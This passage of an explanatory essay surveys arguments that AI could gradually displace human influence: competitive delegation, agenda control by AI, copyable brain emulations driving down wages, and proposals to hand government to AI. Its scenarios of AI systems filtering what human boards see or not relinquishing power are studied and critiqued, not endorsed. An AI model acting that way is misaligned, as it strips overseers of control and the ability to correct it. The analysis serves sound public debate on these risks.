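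Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have so far needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a lasting belief could be. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another could weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows that a pattern can spread through machines, but humans did much of the spreading and little harm resulted.

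The outcome might at first be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for the case where people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Economic growth figures could look excellent in both cases.

One system might correct another, for example if voters made the state restrain companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A correction can also move the problem from one system to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can afford to buy things again, but the state gains power over them by providing their income,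 and they lose influence over it because it no longer depends on their work or taxes.

The argument's claim that institutions would need people less is easier to establish than its claim that they would stop serving them. Rich countries already support many pensioners who will never work again. But pensioners can vote, and their states still need younger people's labour, so their example doesn't show what a state would do if it needed nobody's labour. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no such society has ever existed. They argue from incentives and partial analogies, and they present the outcome as a serious risk rather than a forecast.

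### Earlier stories of gradual failure

Some of these ideas go back to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano observed that trial and error works well for goals people can measure. It can find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, for example, but it can't help Bob find out whether he should. AI would make measurable goals much easier to pursue, so police forces might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. People would notice and correct some of these failures, but the corrections would become too complex for human reasoning, and human influence would fade without any clear moment of loss. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The second half of his essay describes AI systems that seek influence, a scenario closer to AI seizing power.

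Andrew Critch shifted attention from the systems' aims to the competition between their owners. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that can do a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because this lets them make deals faster, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on these companies too much to stop them, and production slowly uses up things that only living creatures need, such as drinking water.

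Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves instead of losing the companies' business, as they do in the original. The ending stays the same. He calls such a process agent-agnostic, because it doesn't matter who carries out which step, and robust, because it recovers from interruptions. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others walk on and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to get one member to leave. Critch argues that aligning or shutting down one company's AI would similarly not be enough, because competitive pressure would reward the next company that took the same step.

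The story seems to leave unexplained why an AI that did what its company's owners wanted would help destroy the water they drink, or why it wouldn't at least warn them. A possible answer is that the owners give up oversight to compete. A weekly meeting keeps the system close to the board's wishes but slows the company down. A board that fears its rivals makes the meeting monthly and then yearly, even if the system warns that it will follow the board's wishes less closely as a result. Every board would prefer that they all stopped cutting oversight, so on this account the disaster happens only if the companies, and the AI systems that negotiate for them, keep failing to agree to stop.

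Kulveit and colleagues quote a later estimate by Critch. He puts the chance that humanity will gradually give up control of the Earth and go extinct as a result at 50 percent, on top of other dangers from AI. Stories like his can help readers understand how an outcome might come about, but they can't support a figure that high.

### A game between two firms

A small game shows the kind of competition the argument depends on. Two firms each decide whether to keep humans in charge or delegate to AI. The numbers are their profits in arbitrary units.

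| | Firm B keeps humans | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps humans** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
| **Firm A delegates** | A gets 14, B gets 4 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If B keeps humans, A earns 14 by delegating and 10 by keeping humans. If B delegates, A earns 8 by delegating and 4 by keeping humans. So A earns more by delegating, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both delegate and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if neither had delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

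Every profit in the table equals 10 + 4d − 6e, where d is 1 if the firm delegates, e is 1 if its rival does, and each is 0 otherwise. Delegating raises a firm's profit by 4 and lowers its rival's by 6, but each firm considers only its own profit, so both delegate.

Now suppose each firm must pay a charge of 5 if it delegates. Delegating alone brings 14 − 5 = 9, which is less than 10. Delegating alongside the rival brings 8 − 5 = 3, which is less than 4. Each firm now does better by keeping humans, whatever the other does, so both keep them and earn 10. Any charge above 4 would work, because a firm gains 4 by delegating.

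When there are more firms, one firm's refusal helps each rival less. Suppose there are twenty pump makers, and the harm of 6 from each firm's delegation is spread equally across the other nineteen. If they all delegate, each still earns 8. A firm that refuses gives up 4 and spares each rival a loss of about 0.3. Its directors may sincerely want the industry to keep human buyers and still conclude that refusing would sacrifice the company and achieve almost nothing.

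The dilemma disappears if we change one entry in the original table, so that the firms earn 12 each when both delegate. Delegating is still the better move whatever the rival does, but both firms now end up with more than the 10 they started with. Competition leads them to a result they would have agreed to anyway, so competitive pressure alone doesn't leave them worse off. The argument works only if there is a shared cost that grows as more firms delegate and that no firm can avoid by choosing not to delegate.

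Even a real dilemma between firms may be good for everyone else. If profits fall from 10 to 8 because pumps have become cheaper, farmers and waterworks benefit, and few people would want a law to protect the old profits. The game represents the displacement of humanity only if the shared loss falls on people in general. Losing the wages and political leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe would count, as would losing the skills people need to take decisions back.

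Separate choices could also erode shared knowledge without anyone intending it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need both general knowledge, which their community shares, and knowledge of their own circumstances. As AI agents give them better advice, they have less reason to learn for themselves, and the shared knowledge erodes because their learning used to add to it. According to a summary by MIT, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate agents make them worse off, and there may be a tipping point. The shared loss could therefore grow because the systems give good advice. This result is theoretical, and it would weaken if AI systems added to the shared knowledge themselves. It also concerns knowledge rather than power, though people who know less are less able to supervise AI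 systems.

### How a group stops deciding

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, addresses how to recognise that people are losing control of a particular institution. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter between them. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the matter. On a board of five directors that decides by majority, for example, any three directors form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

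Moon and Boudreaux describe three mechanisms by which AI could reduce human agency. The simplest is human disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of decision-making roles (Bales used the term more broadly). If the company automates two of the five directors' jobs and leaves the other three to vote, any two of them can decide, so there are only three minimal coalitions.

AI enfranchisement makes AI systems members of the group. Suppose they take over two of the five seats and keep the votes. Only one of the ten minimal coalitions is then entirely human. The two systems can't outvote the three humans, but they can decide any question on which the humans disagree. If an AI system takes a third seat, the systems can pass anything without a human vote, and the two remaining humans need a system's vote to pass anything.

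Under agenda control, humans keep all five board seats, but an AI system chooses which options they see. For example, it reads offers from forty foundries and shows the board three. The directors never learn about the other thirty-seven, but they vote freely, and a count of human votes would show no change. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the mechanisms. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system's authority covers. An override rate could still mislead, because a board that rejects the system's top recommendation and picks its second is still choosing from the system's list.

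In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Boudreaux expects that this would be very hard for people to reverse. Like the pump makers, they might lack the skills to take over again and find it too costly to remove the systems, and AI systems in control would also have to agree to give power back. But the definition doesn't specify who belongs to the last coalition. It could also be a few executives who command obedient AI systems, so the model may describe a loss of power by most people rather than by humanity.

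Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to track such changes over time, because each one may not look alarming on its own. Researchers can use their model to decide what to count, but it doesn't show that institutions will move towards the end state. Whether they do depends on the pressures described above and on how people respond to them.

### How society might push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios, mainly those of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects smaller harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. He objects that their feedback loops all run in one direction, with automation weakening people, which leads to more automation. Real societies, he argues, also contain feedback that works like a thermostat, where a change provokes a reaction that limits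 it. He thinks the scenarios leave this out because they treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers.

Jedlička prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People therefore act both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. His position resembles the choice view, except that he expects a fight rather than a single, orderly choice.

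Jedlička argues that whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it. A bank can likewise fail because customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Such grievances can turn into organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than weavers could. Jedlička also imagines an opposing bloc of "AI loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry and who would defend it.

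Countries would also react differently. The European Union has stronger traditions of labour protection and regulation than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world. People could be divided in their private lives too, since some may grow attached to AI companions while others resent systems that seem to limit their freedom.

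His "social singularity" is the point at which people react to the mere expectation of transformative AI strongly enough to redirect the technology's development. If many people believe a prediction that AI will displace humanity, their reactions could then help prevent the displacement.

The charge that gradual scenarios leave out resistance is partly unfair, because some writers include it but expect it to fail. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss how automated surveillance and policing could make revolt harder. Jedlička acknowledges the point about revolt but finds it peripheral. Christiano, seven years earlier, expected populist campaigns for reform and thought some states might "really put on the brakes" but would then fall behind economically and militarily.

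Jedlička's complaint is stronger if it is that they assume this failure more than they demonstrate it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is an extreme example. In its simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, and standard safeguards only delay this to between 25 and 35 years. But the result depends on assumed parameters and on mechanisms that reinforce one another, so the simulation can't show whether a society that fought back would recover.

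The history Jedlička cites gives his view mixed support. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct effect. The Hollywood writers did better, which the two-firm game may explain. Their union bargained with the major studios together, so no studio could gain an advantage by ignoring the new rules. Public anger changes what firms do if it changes their payoffs enough. A boycott that lowers a delegating firm's payoff by 3 is too weak, because the firm still earns 11 by delegating alone and only 10 by keeping humans. A boycott that lowers it by 5 would work as well as a tax, provided it hit both firms.

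If only firm A faces the charge of 5, A keeps its humans and earns 4, while B delegates and earns 14. Differences between countries therefore help Jedlička's case less than they first appear to. They make a uniform worldwide slide less likely, but a country that restrains its own companies may put them in A's position unless it can also restrict imports from foreign rivals or persuade those rivals' governments to act.

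Some of the anticipatory reaction that Jedlička describes had begun by late 2026. After Meta's AI chief warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. Such demands show that people are not passive, but they don't yet put any company that delegates to AI at a disadvantage.

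Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that some paths may lead to the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that unrest might break out only after years of apparently smooth change. A late revolt would face the problem central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that people lose leverage when their work is no longer needed. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts, but if purchasing staff went on strike after their company had automated purchasing, steel deliveries would not be delayed.

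## The view that copyable minds would outnumber and out-earn humans

The buyers at the pump makers lost their leverage because software could do their work. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson described a future in which the software would be a copy of one of the buyers. If one buyer agrees to a brain scan, and a working model of that brain negotiates steel purchases as well as the buyer did, the company can run each additional copy for the price of another computer. The other buyers then have to compete with the copies for work, even though they never agreed to a scan.

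This argument challenges the choice view more directly than competitive delegation does. Each pump company's board took part in the change, even if none wanted the result. On Hanson's account, humans would end up as a minority with little paid work even if nearly everyone refused to take part.

### One willing lawyer

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) assumes that AI is so hard to design that computers will be able to run a brain before anyone can write an equally capable program. Researchers could still make an upload, or em, without understanding how the whole brain works. They would need to understand only how small parts such as cells and synapses behave, much as programmers can move software to a new machine if they understand the language it is written in, even if they don't know what the software does. Given even crude eyes, ears and fingers, an em could write novels or do mathematics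 for pay, so investors would have a reason to fund more ems.

Hanson's main example is a contract lawyer who has already become an em. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. The lawyer doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. If it can expect to earn enough, she agrees. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own computer, provided it could repay the loan and still live tolerably.

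The copy is already a trained lawyer, so the investor makes the same offer again. Each new copy takes on clients and pushes fees down a little. Copying stops when fees fall to the lowest income at which she would agree to another copy. By then, many lawyers who would not work for so little have lost their work. More lawyers are practising than ever before, but a large share of them are copies of one woman. Copies would take longer to enter trades in which no em is trained. But if wages there covered the cost of training, lenders could pay for copies to learn the trade.

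Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) extends this argument to describe a whole society of ems, or brain emulations. In this scenario, employers train an em for a job and copy it a million times, ems displace humans in most jobs, and the world economy may double every few weeks. Hanson thought cheap ems might arrive within about a century.

### Wages and the cost of a computer

Let w be the hourly wage for some kind of work, and let c be the hourly cost of the hardware and energy that run one em. An additional copy earns w − c more than it costs. While that difference is positive, somebody can profit by making another copy, and each copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers w. With free entry, meaning that anyone may make copies and offer their work, this continues until

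w = c

In a passage of his book reproduced on Econlib, Hanson likewise expects competition to push wages down to roughly the full cost of the hardware.

Suppose c is $2 and a human needs $5 an hour to live. Once the wage approaches $2, a human who works only as fast as an em can't live on it. A human who did two and a half times as much work in an hour would earn just enough.

Ems may insist on more than their running costs. If the least demanding capable em wants a margin of m, the wage falls to c + m. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, asks whether he means wages 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and finds hints of the larger figure. The difference would matter a great deal to the ems, who would earn either $2.02 or $3. Neither wage would support the human, who could live on the em wage only if ems held out for a margin of $3, or 150 percent.

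Hanson calls such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, who complained on Econlib (2016) that much of the book's reasoning was not rigorous, accepts this part. He considers Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans but thinks it would apply to minds that can be copied like software. Over the last few centuries, economies have grown faster than populations, so average wealth has risen. But a factory that makes computers could expand the workforce much faster than parents can.

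Hanson tries to reassure readers by pointing out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived on something like subsistence wages. Caplan thinks such reassurances backfire. According to Econlib, the two still agreed almost completely that the few remaining humans might consume well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to subsist. Those humans would have to live on property, since human wages would fall too.

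### Twenty-three doublings

If a population of 1,000 ems doubles every month, there are 1,000 × 2^t ems after t months. They would outnumber the roughly 8 billion humans once 2^t passes 8,000,000, which happens at t ≈ 22.9, or just under two years.

The starting number makes little difference. Starting with ten ems instead of a thousand would take about 30 months, so refusal by most people would do little to slow the process. If only one person in a million were willing, there would still be 8,000 volunteers. Hanson's argument requires only enough willing ems that they can't agree to keep wages high. He adds that many of the first might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if the law made it easier to get permission to use their brains. If scanning were very expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen ems might fill almost every kind of job.

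But the monthly doubling is only an assumption. Copying a file is quick, but every running em needs a computer, and Hanson himself wrote that ems could multiply only as fast as factories could build their hardware and somebody could pay for it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, gives rough estimates that its author made with AI help. One em running at human speed would need about 20,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip) or their equivalent, mostly for their memory. The essay forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If those chips did nothing else, they could run 2,000 ems, so the original thousand could double once.

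The same essay uses a forecast of 100 million chips by the end of 2027, which implies a doubling about every nine months. At that pace, growing from 2,000 ems to 8 billion would take 16 to 17 years. Electricity would run short long before then. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so one em would need 14 megawatts, and 8 billion would need about two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches Earth. In 1994 Hanson imagined an em seven millimetres tall that thought about 260 times as fast as a human on 16 watts, but he assumed nanomechanical computers that nobody has built. Whether ems could ever outnumber humans depends much more on how little hardware and electricity a brain model can run on than on how easily people could copy it.

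The writer Holden Karnofsky argues that the copies could help remove this limit. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* defines his "digital people" as extremely detailed computer simulations of specific people. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, also on Cold Takes, he concedes that they might be poor substitutes for humans in jobs that require a body or meeting people in person. But he thinks they could do everything needed to make more computers, such as directing mining robots, designing better chips, running automated factories and improving solar panels. More computers would allow more digital people, who could build still more computers and eventually look for metal and energy beyond the Earth.

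Karnofsky compares the effect of copyable minds to that of a "Duplicator", an imaginary machine that copies people. He thinks such a machine could make the economy double every year or month instead of every few decades. His account gives reasons to think each stage is possible, but it doesn't establish how fast the whole loop would run. A digital engineer might design a chip factory in an afternoon, but robots would still need time to build it.

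### Who gains while computers are scarce

Suppose an em's computer costs $2 an hour to build and run, but computers are so scarce that an em's work still sells for $30 an hour. An em that rents its computer for $10 an hour keeps $20, so another em offers the owner $15 and a third offers $25. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how copying bids up the price of computing until it meets the falling wage. The wage again equals what an em pays for its computer, but now the computer's owner receives most of it.

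| Per hour | Plentiful computers | Scarce computers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an em's work | $2 | $30 |
| Cost of building and running its computer | $2 | $2 |
| Rent the em pays | $2 | $30 |
| Owner's profit | $0 | $28 |
| A human who needs $5 | Can't live on wages | Can live on wages |

Scarce hardware therefore protects human workers and enriches whoever owns the computers. But a profit of $28 an hour gives everyone else a reason to build computers too, so the protection would end unless a law or a shortage of factories or power stopped them.

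Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to AI. In the short term, machines and buildings may be harder to multiply than AI workers. That would push wages down, but technical progress could make labour productive enough to hold wages steady or raise them. In the long run, Epoch AI expects progress to slow, and land and energy to become the main constraints because investment can't create more of them. It finds it highly plausible that human wages would then fall below subsistence.

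Hanson is more cheerful because he expects total wealth to rise. Someone who owned shares in the firms that lend to ems could stop working and still grow richer. He advises readers to diversify their assets and suggests they might even sell fractions of their future wages. This is sound advice if he is right, but people who own little and need their wages to live would find it hard to follow.

### Where people could still decide

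A person who refuses a scan prevents anyone from copying her brain, but competition from copied minds still lowers her wage. People could change the outcome only by acting through governments or by refusing in large numbers to buy what copied minds produce. Governments could license scans, limit copying or control the computers that run the copies.

Scanning would be the easiest to police because no one could do it secretly in a garage. The 2026 essay estimates that scanning a human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and the process would destroy the brain. But a single successful scan might be enough, because the useful information would come to a few petabytes, which would fit in one server room and could be copied by a thief.

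Hanson doubts that limits on copying would hold. Without a world government or strong international agreements, he expects some country to develop ems anyway, and he thinks people could hide illegal copies with encryption. He also worries that pirates who stole a single copy of an em might secretly enslave millions of copies of it. But copies need chips to do any work. If each em needed 20,000 chips, an illegal workforce of a thousand would use half of the world's AI chips, and inspectors would surely notice. If each needed only one chip, the same workforce could fit in a modest data centre. A cap on copying would therefore become harder to enforce as ems became cheap enough to threaten many jobs.

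Shulman adds that a country with strict rules might not be able to keep them. If one country allowed ems and its economy doubled every month, it could overtake a neighbour within seven months even if it started with 1 percent of the neighbour's output. The neighbour would then face pressure to drop its restrictions, and might also face a much stronger army. Slower growth in hardware would weaken this argument by giving the two governments more time to negotiate.

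Hanson would rather tax ems and their copies than forbid them, and give the proceeds to the people who lost out. He thinks nearly everyone could gain, since the economy would still grow faster than it would without ems. He acknowledges that if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. He also opposes delay, because computers would keep improving during the political debate, which would make a later transition more sudden and give the first few ems a larger advantage.

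The ems would have choices too, since the lawyer's copies could agree to limit their numbers and keep fees high. Hanson expects some families of copies to do this, but as with any cartel, the agreement would fail if another capable lawyer were willing to work for less.

### Copies that would die for one another

Shulman thinks that competition would favour ems who are willing to be deleted for the sake of a group, which he calls a superorganism. He guesses that copying a rested worker for each task and deleting the copy afterwards could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Training many copies and keeping only the best would also mean deleting the rest. Most people would object to being deleted, but members of a superorganism would consent.

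Some copies might consent to being deleted because they regarded another copy as themselves. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. This is weak evidence that copies would consent, since philosophers risk nothing by answering and the question wasn't about deleting one copy while others continued. Other copies might consent because they cared about a cause more than their own lives, as some soldiers do.

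When wages are near subsistence, a small advantage is enough to drive out rivals. Suppose every em costs $2 an hour to run, but members of a superorganism get 10 percent more done in that hour. Competition among superorganisms would lower the price of an ordinary em's hourly output to about $1.82 ($2 ÷ 1.1), so ordinary ems could no longer pay for the computers they run on.

Shulman also thinks that superorganisms could bring competition under control. A government could staff its police and civil service with copies that shared the same tested loyalties, and regularly replace them with fresh copies to keep their views from drifting. Two states that distrusted each other could each contribute copies to joint inspection teams, then reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state to erase any military secrets they had learned. Superorganisms might thus enforce a limit on copying and eventually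 create a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making body at the top. Shulman warns that the same methods could support a permanent dictatorship.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that loyalty is usually strong within a family or a team and much weaker within a nation, and he sees no reason why copying would reverse this. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may not be possible to merge their knowledge into one mind. A company that kept going back to the same saved worker would lose much of that knowledge. Property, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. For example, an em could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

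Hanson's reply is persuasive against the idea that one group would come to include the whole world, though he grants that copies of the same worker would cooperate somewhat better than strangers. Even if he is right, human workers would lose their jobs to ems just as surely, whether the ems were willing to die for one another or only traded with one another.

### Emulation has fallen behind AI

The most damaging objection to Hanson's scenario is that human-level AI might arrive before ems do. In a talk about his book, Hanson said that experienced AI researchers usually told him their field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries, which left plenty of time for ems to arrive first. AI has since advanced far faster, while emulation remains a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues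 estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

Mapping has made the clearest progress. The first wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. In September 2026 researchers published a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, covering about 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece that researchers had densely mapped by late 2025 contained about 120,000. A comparable piece of human brain contained about 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully checked 104.

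Running a brain model is harder still, because a map doesn't show how each neuron behaves. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips. Asimov Press reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, taking about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain activity. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan. Most brain models also keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can't learn. An em with this limitation could not do a buyer's job, because it would soon forget what the foundry had offered.

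Eon Systems, the company that put a fly model in a simulated body, said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain, which is about 500 times larger than a fly's, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Max Schons, a co-author of the emulation report, is more cautious in his Asimov Press essay. He expects a well-tested emulation of a fly-sized brain in three to eight years, a mouse for about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and a human for tens of billions by the late 2040s, though the human emulation could cost ten times as much and arrive 20 to 50 years later. An older statistical model by Anders Sandberg, discussed in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* on Overcoming Bias, gave a 50 percent chance of success before 2059, if emulation is possible.

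Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from data on many brains, with no particular person's memories. Hanson's argument depends on copying a worker who already knows the job, but a generic emulation would first have to learn a profession, such as law, before it could be copied to do that work.

Even a perfect em might be too expensive to employ. At $2 per chip per hour, the 2026 essay's 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior human expert. Costs would have to halve eight times to match the expert, and about fifteen times to reach the $2 in the earlier example. Current hardware could perhaps run an em at five times human speed, which would narrow the gap but not close it. The essay also argues that AI will already be doing such work far more cheaply by then, so emulations would be useful only where somebody specifically needs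 a human mind. Better methods may compress brain models enormously, but the essay gives no estimate of how much.

### Copies of AI systems

If AI comes first, Hanson's em economy will probably never exist in the form he described. But most of the wage argument requires only a capable worker that people can copy, and an AI system could be that worker. The abstract of Shulman's 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, already described intelligent software in general.

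| Step in the argument | Brain emulations | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A copyable mind can do skilled work | Not yet | Yes, for many tasks done on a computer |
| Each copy starts with the original's skills | It would | Yes |
| A copy costs less than a human | No, at an estimated $40,000 an hour | Yes, for tasks such as drafting a memo |
| Anyone can make copies | Only with access to a scan | Partly, since some developers publish their models and others don't |
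| Copies can build more computers without people | No | No, people still run mines, chip factories and power stations |

The memo illustrates the wage formula. The 2026 essay puts the price of having a leading AI model write 2,000 words at a few cents. An expert who charged $200 an hour and took three hours would cost $600. Where the AI system's memo is good enough, competition can push the price of a memo towards the cost of computing, which the expert can't match. Hardware also limits AI models less than it limits ems. The essay assumes that one running instance of a leading model needs 8 to 16 chips, so the 40 million chips that could run 2,000 ems could run 2.5 to 5 million AI instances.

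Some parts of Hanson's story change when it is applied to AI systems. Nobody has to volunteer for a scan, so the willing minority consists of the companies that build and run the systems. The lawyer agreed to a copy only if it would have a life worth living, but today's companies don't have to offer an AI system any such terms, so the margin m disappears. The company that runs the system also takes the difference between w and c, and decides how many copies to run. For now, therefore, the people who own AI systems out-earn the people who compete with them, whereas in Hanson's story the ems themselves would out-earn humans.

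That makes the choice view more plausible in one respect, because a few large companies are easier to find and regulate than a scattered population of ems that pay for their own copies. But the buyer and the lawyer still can't stop a company from copying its AI system, just as they couldn't stop a willing colleague from selling her scan.

### Work that people want from people

Humans might keep their jobs if customers preferred them. Some people will always want a human nurse, priest or guitar teacher, and making more copies can't lower the wage for work that only a human can do. Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers, but only because early ems would lack good bodies. A preference for human company could last much longer than that limitation.

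Customers must still have money to spend. Suppose humans spend 60 percent of their income on one another's services and 40 percent on food, housing and goods that machines supply. The 60 percent comes back to them as wages, but the 40 percent goes to the owners of the machines. To keep buying at the same rate, humans must replace that 40 percent with outside income, such as dividends, rent, welfare payments or sales to ems. Each dollar of outside income then supports $2.50 of total income, of which $1.50 is wages.

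A preference for human work can spread wealth from people who own assets to people who don't, and it could keep many of those without assets employed. Without any outside income, humans could still grow food and trade among themselves, but they would need land and energy, which they would have to keep from richer bidders.

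## The view that handing control to trustworthy AI can serve people

Governments would have the job of keeping land and energy from richer bidders. Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans would eventually give that job to AI systems, along with much of the rest of governing. They favour this for the sake of humans, who they argue may live better under AI systems than under human politicians if developers can make those systems trustworthy.

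Scott Alexander defended this idea in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He says critics confuse it with successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests suffer. Handoverism is the view that humans should put their own interests first, but that putting aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests well. Alexander calls successionism very bad and handoverism plausible. A successionist and a handoverist might welcome the same AI government, but only the handoverist would object if it began to neglect people.

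The writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among core staff inside them (Parekh, 2026, *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*). She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the figure is best taken as an impression. It also includes people who are merely resigned to a handover. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI company who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying.

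### Government as a service

Alexander thinks handing control to AI sounds absurd mainly to people with a nationalist picture of the state, in which a leader's role is to be one of us. He prefers a liberal picture, in which the state exists to help individuals pursue their own goals and provides order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, a city would use them. Alexander sees no reason to treat legislators differently, or a president, who is also supposed to be a public servant.

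But a city council can dismiss rubbish collectors who leave the bins full, and courts and police will back its decision. No higher authority can dismiss a government that controls the courts and the police. Voters can remove human governments because officials and soldiers usually respect election results. An AI government would be a service provider in the same sense as the rubbish collectors only if people could still remove it.

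### From loyal soldiers to a godlike ruler

Alexander describes five forms of handover, from weakest to strongest, and warns that all are speculative. In the weakest, which he calls Kemalist AI, humans still make the laws, but the army consists of AI systems loyal to democracy itself. The name presumably alludes to Turkey, where the army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic.

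Like Kulveit and colleagues, Alexander thinks rulers behave better because they need workers and soldiers. He adds that most of these people believe in democracy. Once AI systems do the work and the fighting, a tyrant only needs the AI systems to obey. If they obey the president, the president can stage a coup at any time. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve each order, those few people can share the country among themselves. Requiring most voters to personally approve every order would be safer, but Alexander doubts anyone would adopt that rule. He therefore wants AI soldiers whose own values include democracy, and he regards this as a more final version of the trust that countries already place in human soldiers.

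Human soldiers make up their minds separately, while a million copies of one AI system would probably reach the same verdict. If the copies misjudged who had won a disputed election, no regiment would dissent. Turkey's history also counts against relying on an army to guard the republic, since its army overthrew elected governments in the republic's name.

Alexander's next form, President Claude, keeps the loyal AI army and adds an AI head of government. He imagines that corrupt politicians keep winning elections with AI-optimised propaganda, and that a constitutional amendment lets an AI system stand against them. The candidate, a future version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, cannot lie, wants only to serve the public, knows when to ask for advice, and has policy opinions closer to yours than any human candidate's. Alexander notes that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama did not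 need a president who looked like them, and asks why voters would insist on a human.

He expects readers to answer that the machine must have a hidden flaw, and asks them to suppose that it has none. This is a fair way to ask whether rule by AI is bad in itself, but real voters could not make that assumption. They would be like Ajeya Cotra's eight-year-old heir, who must hire someone to run a company without being able to tell which applicants are honest.

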